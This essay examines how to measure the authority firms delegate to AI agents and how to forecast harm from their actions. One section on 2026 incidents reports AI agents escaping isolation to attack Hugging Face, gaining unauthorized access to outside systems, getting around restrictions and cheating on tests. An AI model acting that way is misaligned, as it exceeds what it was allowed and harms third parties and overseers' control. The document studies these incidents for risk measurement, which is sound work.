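Only a survey can show how common delegation is across the economy, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether respondents understand the question. The Census Bureau already tests its questions in interviews where people complete a short questionnaire and then discuss it, according to a Census Bureau (2024) protocol. The White House office that reviews government surveys made such testing a condition of approving the latest AI supplement, according to the Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*.

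An expert group at the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, found that broad questions such as "Have you used AI?" often fail because people aren't sure what counts. Its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence through household surveys* (2025) recommends asking about specific activities or areas of life. The advice is for household surveys, but it should also apply to firms. An agency surveying firms could ask, "In the past week, did any software pay money, change a customer's record or send a message outside the company without an employee approving it first?" A manager can answer that without knowing what an AI agent is. Payroll software would also produce a yes, so the next question would have to be whether AI chose the action.

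The sample should also heavily overrepresent large firms. Going by Allen's count of American firms, only about 90 of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents would have 250 or more employees, and any percentage for them could be off by ten points either way. With replies from 2,000 large firms, the margin would be about two points, and giving each of them less weight would keep the national figure accurate.

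Audit logs are the best source for the number of unattended actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls for logs that nobody can secretly alter and that tie each action to the person whose authority the agent was using. For the shop, such a log would distinguish the refunds an employee approved from those the agent paid alone, which the AI provider's records can't do. The most practical design may be to survey many firms and check their answers against logs from a small subsample.

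### Reading the code that runs an agent

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested code inspection on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. They scored each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the system can take, and how well its environment is sealed off from the computer and the internet. The other three concern oversight: whether the agents follow a fixed sequence, whether they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

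Inspectors can read some scores directly from a setting. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values. "Always" makes the agent seek input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until a person ends the run, and "never" lets it run without waiting for anyone. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score for human input, and eight received it for actions, which generally meant they could run any code. All ten kept some form of log.

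Three researchers scored the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well on human involvement (0.65) but poorly on actions (0.30), because developers can add their own tools, whose effects are hard to judge from the toolkit's settings. This is a serious weakness, since measuring authority starts with establishing which actions are permitted.

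If the shop's two agents ran in similarly sealed environments, the method would also rank them in the wrong order on impact. The coding agent would score "higher" for actions because it can run any code, while the refund agent would score "middle" because it can use only the tools the shop gave it. The coding agent would therefore appear to have more impact, although only the refund agent can lose money. The method scores what an agent could do in general and does not account for whether its actions can be reversed.

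Code is probably better evidence of the approval rule than a manager's answer, though. An inspector could find the $50 threshold and see that the cap resets at midnight, which the manager may not know. But a system can consult its user while several subordinate agents work without consulting anyone, so the inspector has to trace each agent. The code also won't show whether the employee who approves large refunds reads the complaints.

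Cihon and colleagues also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, although one application, Composio, consistently let agents run code outside the protected environment. If this pattern holds elsewhere, researchers could learn a lot about many deployments from the defaults of a few toolkits. In early 2025, Cihon and colleagues suggested using AI to score every open-source AutoGen application. Models have since become much better at reading code, so the main obstacle now is probably access to private companies' code.

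### What suppliers disclose

A firm that buys an agent may be unable to complete the list unless its supplier explains how the product works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. Eight of the 45 concern safety and evaluation, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents, and no public information was found for 135 of them. Enterprise products, which matter most here, had the largest gaps, with 66% of these entries missing, compared with 44% for chat products.

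A missing entry doesn't mean the safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and a supplier may tell customers things it doesn't publish. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The Index found that 20 of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some enterprise platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which a manager may hesitate to do over a few unusual refunds. Ten products provide detailed traces of what the agent did, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they have reached a usage limit.

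HubSpot Breeze lets businesses build agents from templates and, like Claude Code, lets the customer decide when agents need approval. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically when data change and works in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues rate such agents at levels 1 to 3 on the Knight Institute scale while the customer is designing them and at level 5 once they run on automatic triggers.

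The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also found that developers described their agents' capabilities much more fully than their risk management. The two editions chose agents by different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

### What statistical agencies plan

Britain's ONS has come closest to promising official data on agents, by expressing interest in measuring agentic workflows. It acknowledges that its headline figure counts light and deeply embedded use of AI the same. By March 2027 it aims to choose its priority topics for measurement and recommend whether to produce a separate set of economic accounts for AI. Agents may not be among those topics, and even if they are, the ONS would still have to add a question to its survey. It could do so quickly, because the survey runs every fortnight and gained new AI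 questions as recently as June.

The US Census Bureau is considering publishing results from its AI supplement more than once a year, according to Learn Laws. More frequent results would help only if the supplement asked about approval. Eurostat's business survey covers the purposes of AI use, how firms acquire it and what they do to prevent bias, according to ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025). Since it already asks about bias prevention, it could reasonably ask about approval too.

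The OECD's published statistics still classify firms' use of AI by technology, purpose and size. Tilo (2026), in *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms*, reports that workflow automation is among the widely used technologies, but that label could cover the shop's refund agent or a tool that sorts email. The OECD also repeated its surveys this year, reaching more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. Surveying both groups would suit this subject well, because workers could report agents their managers don't know about and how carefully people check the agents' actions.

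The OECD also interviewed practitioners at 25 organizations in 11 countries, including AI developers, businesses and public bodies, for *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026). None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let agents work alone up to set checkpoints, where a person has to review or approve the work, and deployment was mainly in areas where errors were limited or reversible. Twenty-five organizations are too few to show how common these practices are, but their answers suggest that people who run agents already think about approval and reversibility, and so could answer questions about them.

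### Objections

The most practical objection is the burden on respondents. The Census Bureau cut the core of its survey from 26 questions to 16 to keep it within ten minutes, according to PolicyRisk's *Census Wants to Keep Asking Businesses About the Future*, and the version with the AI supplement took about 20 minutes. Only about one business in ten replies, and a long form on agents could lower that share further.

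Most firms would never see the long form, however. Asking only the quarter of firms that use AI a one-minute question about unapproved actions would add about 2.5% to the survey's total response time. Only firms that said yes would get the long form's six items. A large bank could not describe hundreds of deployments, but it could list them and answer the six items for a few that the agency picked at random. This sample would not catch every dangerous agent, but it would give an unbiased estimate if the bank's list was complete.

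Firms also have good reasons for secrecy. If customers learned that nobody checks refunds below $50, some would make several $49 claims. Statistical agencies can keep individual answers confidential and publish totals, much as they do with sales and payroll figures. They could also ask for ranges instead of exact limits. In the British regulators' latest survey, 105 financial firms answered detailed questions about their agents, so secrecy doesn't rule out collecting this kind of data, at least for regulators.

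Secrecy is a stronger objection to code inspection, because the code reveals much more than the approval rule. A firm could let its own auditor do the scoring and report only the results, though outsiders would then have to trust the auditor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that the leading AI developers, whose agents may do much more damage, disclose at least what agents may do in AI research without human approval, which decisions the company will never delegate, and any cases where agents got around those limits. They would also disclose how they keep the people who approve agents' proposals from rubber-stamping them, which the approval rule alone can't show.

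Definitions also go out of date, and any question that names a technology can become outdated, as happened with "virtual agents". By February 2026 there were enough competing definitions for the OECD to publish a comparison, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. The ITU's experts warn that lists of AI activities need frequent updating, which makes results harder to compare over time.

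Questions about paying money, deleting records or contacting customers should last longer, because firms did these things before computers and will still do them when today's products are gone. The follow-up question about whether AI chose the action would still need a definition of AI, but an error there would affect only firms that had already reported unapproved actions. When an agency has to change its wording, it can ask half the sample the old question and half the new one for a few rounds. If the Census Bureau had done this in November 2025, economists would not have had to estimate how much of that autumn's jump in AI use was real.

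## What measured autonomy implies for forecasts of deployment risk

Direct measurements of delegated authority are scarce and adoption figures are plentiful, so it is tempting to forecast harm from adoption. The simplest version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms are adopting AI agents quickly.
2. A firm that adopts an agent hands authority over to it.
3. Harm grows with the authority that firms hand over.
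4. So harm from agents will grow as fast as adoption does.

### Testing the premises

Some firms are adopting agents quickly, but in McKinsey's surveys nearly all the growth came from large organizations that already had them. A forecaster who applies their 13-point rise in scaling to the whole economy is assuming that other firms will behave like this small and unusual group.

Forecasts that infer deployment risk from adoption rates are weakest where they assume that adopting an agent means giving it authority. Among British financial firms, 80% had agents, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy, and between 22% and 70% let them take at least some actions without approval. Depending on what counts as authority, the adoption rate might overstate delegation only slightly or by a factor of 40. Firms can also give more authority to agents they already have, which would not change the adoption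 rate.

It is much safer to assume that more authority brings more harm than to assume that doubling authority doubles harm. Suppose a company has ten tasks it could give to an agent, each involving the same number of actions and the same error rate. A mistake costs $1 in the first task, $2 in the second, and so on, doubling up to $512 in the tenth. If the company delegates the tasks in that order, the first five expose it to only 3% of the expected harm from all ten. Delegating the other five doubles the number of delegated tasks and multiplies the expected harm by 33.

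Risk also depends on how much an agent can access. Gartner (2026) separates an agent's ability to act from the scope of access a firm grants it, and thinks failures are most likely where organizations confuse the two. A bot that pays refunds without approval can do far less damage if it can see only one country's orders than if it can reach the company's main bank account.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true, because it also depends on each quantity growing in proportion to the one before. Harm could grow more slowly than adoption if most new adopters buy agents that ask for permission, and much faster if existing adopters let their agents act without asking.

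### An exposure model

Insurers deal with a similar problem. A motor insurer that knew only how many households owned a car would have little idea what claims to expect. It also needs to know how much people drive, how often they crash and what a crash costs. The equivalent for agents is:

H = Σ N × p × D

H is the expected harm over some period, and Σ sums over all deployments. For each deployment, N is the number of actions the agent takes without anyone's prior approval, p is the chance that a given action goes wrong, and D is the average damage when one does.

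The shop's two agents show why all three terms are necessary. The refund bot makes 600 unapproved refunds a week, averaging $20. If one in 200 goes to the wrong customer, the shop should expect to lose 600 × 1/200 × $20 = $60 a week. The coding agent takes 18,200 unapproved actions a week, and perhaps one in 100 is a mistake. That makes 182 mistakes, about 60 times as many as the refund bot makes, but they do less harm because each costs almost nothing when the programmers can throw away the copy of the software the agent works on.

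The formula leaves out actions that a person approves, but rubber-stamped actions belong in N too.

An invented economy of one million firms can illustrate how the adoption figure affects a forecast. Suppose that a typical firm with agents lets them take 1,000 actions a week without approval, that one in 10,000 of these actions goes wrong, and that the average mistake costs $500.

| Share of firms with agents acting unapproved | Who does the work | Unapproved actions a week | Mistakes a week | Expected harm a week |
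|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All these firms equally | 400 million | 40,000 | $20 million |
| 2% | All these firms equally | 20 million | 2,000 | $1 million |
| 2% | The busiest 1% of these firms do half | 39.6 million | 3,960 | $2 million |
| 2% | The busiest 1% of these firms do 95% | 396 million | 39,600 | $19.8 million |

The 40% is McKinsey's figure for large organizations scaling agents, which a forecaster might carelessly apply to every firm. The 2% is close to the 1.8% of British businesses that reported using AI tools to make decisions automatically in DSIT's survey. Neither figure measures the input the formula requires, but using one instead of the other changes the forecast by a factor of 20.

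The last two rows keep the typical firm at 1,000 actions a week and add a few very busy ones. With 2% adoption, 20,000 firms have agents, so the busiest 1% are 200 firms. If those 200 do half of all the work, each takes about 99,000 actions a week, and the total roughly doubles. If they do 95% of it, each takes about 1.9 million, and the total is almost back to the original forecast. Someone who wrongly applied the 40% to every firm could therefore get nearly the right answer by accident, because counting too many firms offsets ignoring the heaviest users.

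Concentration also means that harm and adoption can grow at different rates. In the third row, if another 20,000 typical firms start using agents, adoption doubles but expected harm rises by only half. If the 200 busy firms double their agents' workload instead, expected harm rises by the same amount but adoption doesn't change. That increase in workload would be hard to detect in a survey, because a random sample of 10,000 firms would include about two of the busy 200 on average and would have about a one-in-seven chance of including none.

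The published usage studies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Databricks don't report how unevenly agents' work is spread across firms. OpenAI's Codex records show that use is uneven across individuals, and large firms do more of everything, so the work is probably concentrated in a small share of firms. But it is hard to say whether the busiest 1% do half of the work or nearly all of it, and in this example that uncertainty changes the result by a factor of ten.

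Expected harm is also an average, which can conceal very different risks. Suppose each of the 20,000 firms has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an agent. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, about 200 firms will lose money in almost every year, and an insurer could cover them without much difficulty. But if all the firms run the same model and one flaw affects them all at once, they will lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $20 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so a forecast needs to state separately how many deployments could fail at once.

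### Actions that are both irreversible and unwatched

In Anthropic's study of tool calls, about 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible and about 27% showed no sign of human involvement. A forecast of deployment risk also requires the share of calls that were both.

Human approval and the ability to undo an action can partly substitute for each other. A person who checks an irreversible action beforehand has a chance to stop a mistake, and a mistake an agent makes alone can be repaired afterwards if the action is reversible. An irreversible action that no one checks has neither protection.

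The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 0.8% of calls. If people are as likely to be involved in irreversible calls as in any others, it is 0.8% × 27%, or about 0.2%.

Suppose the agents run by a provider's customers make a billion calls a week. As before, assume that one call in 10,000 goes wrong and that an irreversible, unwatched mistake costs $500.

| Share of calls that are irreversible and unwatched | Calls a week | Expected harm a week |
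|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | $0 |
| 0.2%, if the two are independent | 2.2 million | $108,000 |
| 0.8% | 8 million | $400,000 |

If the forecaster skipped this step and assumed that every mistake in an unwatched call cost $500, the total would be $13.5 million, 125 times the middle estimate. If each reversible mistake cost $5 to fix, those in unwatched calls would add about $134,000 a week, slightly more than the irreversible ones in the middle row. The damage figures are invented, but they show that a forecast can be badly wrong about harm even when its usage data are accurate.

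The overlap between irreversible calls and calls without human involvement could be smaller or larger than 0.2%. Careful firms put people where mistakes are permanent, as ExxonMobil does with its wells, which would push the overlap towards zero. But Anthropic counts emails to customers as irreversible, and firms often build systems to send them so that nobody has to. It graded some calls by agents sorting customer-service requests as highly autonomous. Claude may also have overestimated human involvement. If people took part in only 60% of calls, the estimate assuming independence would be 0.32%.

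The 0.8% could also be too high because rare categories are very sensitive to labelling mistakes. If Claude wrongly marked one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would account for about 5,000 of the roughly 8,000 calls labelled irreversible in the sample. Anthropic classified the same calls on both points, so it could calculate the overlap from its existing labels and then check a few thousand calls more carefully. That would probably improve forecasts more than another survey of adoption.

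### Where the serious incidents of 2026 arose

A forecast also needs an error rate, which is hard to estimate by comparing incident records with surveys of firms that use AI. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved AI developers' own agents, in testing or internal use, and the surveys don't count those agents.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype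 that the company never intended to release. Customers could not have adopted the prototype, so even a perfect survey of them would have missed it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the impact was minimal.

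OpenAI has published a longer series of cases. It disclosed six safety incidents while introducing a new process for employees to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). An error rate estimated from the cases known in the summer would have left them out, and a count of recent incidents is likely to be too low for the same reason.

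Incidents also happen outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's own evaluations produced 18 of them, companies shared two anonymously, and 24 come from public documents. METR believes that most of those 24 happened in real use. But 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post, so the list includes very little about incidents at ordinary companies. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

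The catalogue is also a poor source for p in the formula, even for the agents it does cover. METR found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests and listed only the most interesting. The catalogue includes only deliberate overreach, so it would leave out a case where the shop's refund bot misread an order number and paid the wrong person. Mistakes like that could easily make up most of the harm from business agents.

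#### One rate or several?

Most incident reports omit the denominator, which is the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. A typical entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), describes what happened and explains why the event counts as an incident, but doesn't record how many agents were running. Ten such entries could mean that agents are dangerous or that a great many of them are running.

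Anthropic did publish how many transcripts, or records of individual runs, it searched. It found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million.

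The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a far higher rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a hacking exercise and ran it without the safeguards included in Anthropic's general-release models.

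The highest of these rates is about 25 million times the lowest. They aren't quite comparable, because the Institute's test used a newer model and the severity of the actions differed, but most of the gap must come from the setting. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed signs of internet access, such as a web address, and an agent can't break into a real system it can't reach. A forecast based on the one-in-five rate for office agents would predict far too many disasters, while the one-in-120-million rate averages in a huge amount of activity in which nothing could go wrong.

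Anthropic argues that the behaviour in its four cases is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also says that the models never went beyond trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and that in some cases they tried to stop. This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to apply the rates from hacking tests to a refund bot. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm. The October report also includes cases from internal use in which nobody had asked for a cyberattack.

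The rates should also change as developers fix what went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default. If these measures work, the 2026 rates will overstate the danger from the same tests in 2027, though more capable models could increase that danger.

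It seems best to forecast harm from AI developers' agents separately from harm from other firms' agents. There are few developers, but they run very large numbers of agents, some on models nobody else has, and they sometimes test dangerous skills on purpose. None of this depends on how many retailers or banks adopt agents. A forecast based on the adoption rate would therefore leave out the source of several of the year's worst incidents. Using those incidents to estimate how often retailers' agents fail would add a second error.

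Better data on incidents may depend on companies' goodwill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover the events at OpenAI. OpenAI was developing a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents in training, evaluation and deployment. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. For forecasting, the logs would also need to count the runs or actions of the same type in which nothing went wrong.

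### Error rates may rise with the number of agents

So far we have assumed that the chance of an action going wrong is fixed for each deployment. That chance may rise with the number of agents working together, and if so, expected harm will grow faster than activity.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single Claude agents and to teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. In one job, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

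With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. Of the 100 test cases, 28 were patients with sepsis, so the teams' programs missed about 17 more of them, and the exercise's rules treat any missed case as fatal. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only five points for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

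More capable models don't always do worse in teams. In a second job, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Either result would be hard to forecast from a test of a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. In the sepsis task, these differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The link was much weaker in the news task, where it consistently explained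 part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Suppose a company replaces one agent with a team, the number of actions taken without approval quadruples, and the chance that each goes wrong rises by half. Expected harm is then six times as high. A survey of agent adoption would miss this increase because the company would count as a user both before and after the change. The problem is not just theoretical, since about a quarter of the large American companies in KPMG's latest survey reported multi-agent systems, though that may include some still being built.

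The size of the effect in ordinary businesses is very uncertain. Every team in the study ran on Claude models, and the researchers chose tasks where earlier work had already found a gap. Lower safety scores also came with lower costs, and the agents had instructions to care about both, so a lower score isn't simply an error. A typical office task doesn't force that choice, or at least not as starkly.

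The study also found that firms can remove most of the gap by organizing their agents differently. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best results came from appointing one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, and having the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. So two firms with the same number of agents, running the same model, could have very different error rates. A forecaster would need to know which person or agent is responsible for the whole result.

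### Alarm, calm and the data that would separate them

The case for alarm is that a firm can easily widen an agent's authority. Buying and installing a system takes months and usually shows up in budgets and surveys, but widening its authority can take seconds. If the shop raised its refund bot's daily cap from $2,000 to $20,000 without installing anything new, the fault that could have cost it up to $8,000 over a weekend could cost up to $80,000.

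A supplier could increase AI agents' authority at many firms at once by changing a default setting. If a supplier with 10,000 customers stopped requiring approval by default and most customers kept the new setting, as developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults, thousands of firms would delegate more authority on the same day, some without noticing.

Deployment risk may be lower than one would expect from the rapid growth in agents' activity, because firms seem to hand over authority first where mistakes do little harm. Coding makes up about half of the calls in Anthropic's study, few British financial firms let agents trade or start payments, and the organizations that the OECD interviewed mostly used agents where errors were limited or reversible. If this holds generally, agents' mistakes do much less damage on average than mistakes in a random sample of a firm's decisions would, and most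 of the growth in agents' activity is in low-stakes work.

Both arguments could be right, one about the present and the other about the next few years. In the example of the ten tasks, a company that has delegated the five where mistakes do the least harm has an excellent safety record. That record contains no information about the more harmful tasks, though managers might naturally take it as evidence that they can delegate those too. A forecast based on it would be particularly misleading, because harm would stay low for years and then rise steeply with little change in adoption.

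A good record on the same task is better evidence, but it takes a long time to accumulate. If employees check 300 refunds in a row and find no mistakes, the shop can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 600 refunds a week, that allows up to about six mistakes a week. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, employees would have to check 30,000 refunds, which would take almost a year. Small firms will therefore often widen an agent's authority before they can know whether it is safe to do so, although this may be a reasonable risk when mistakes cost $20.

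Researchers could tell the two cases apart by comparing the share of irreversible actions taken without human involvement with the share for all actions. Anthropic's figure for all calls is about 27%. If firms are careful about where they delegate, the figure for irreversible calls should be much lower, say 5%, and stay low as agents' total activity grows. If firms relax their controls mainly for convenience, the two figures should be close together or getting closer. A single measurement would be useful, but measuring the change over a year would be much more useful.

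Records of permission changes would show what firms do before they delegate more. Suppliers of agent software could count how many customers raised a spending limit or removed an approval step in each quarter, how many agent actions those customers had checked beforehand, and how many later reversed the change. If most increases follow thousands of checked actions with few corrections, firms are probably learning from experience. A burst of increases soon after installation or a change in the supplier's defaults would suggest that the increases result from the software's settings.

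Neither measure would show how much damage agents' mistakes cause. To estimate that, firms would have to record the losses from mistakes and the total number of actions for each kind of action. A payments company that recorded 40 wrong payments out of two million, with an average loss of $300, would give a forecaster both p and D for one kind of action. Reports of spectacular incidents can't supply those numbers.
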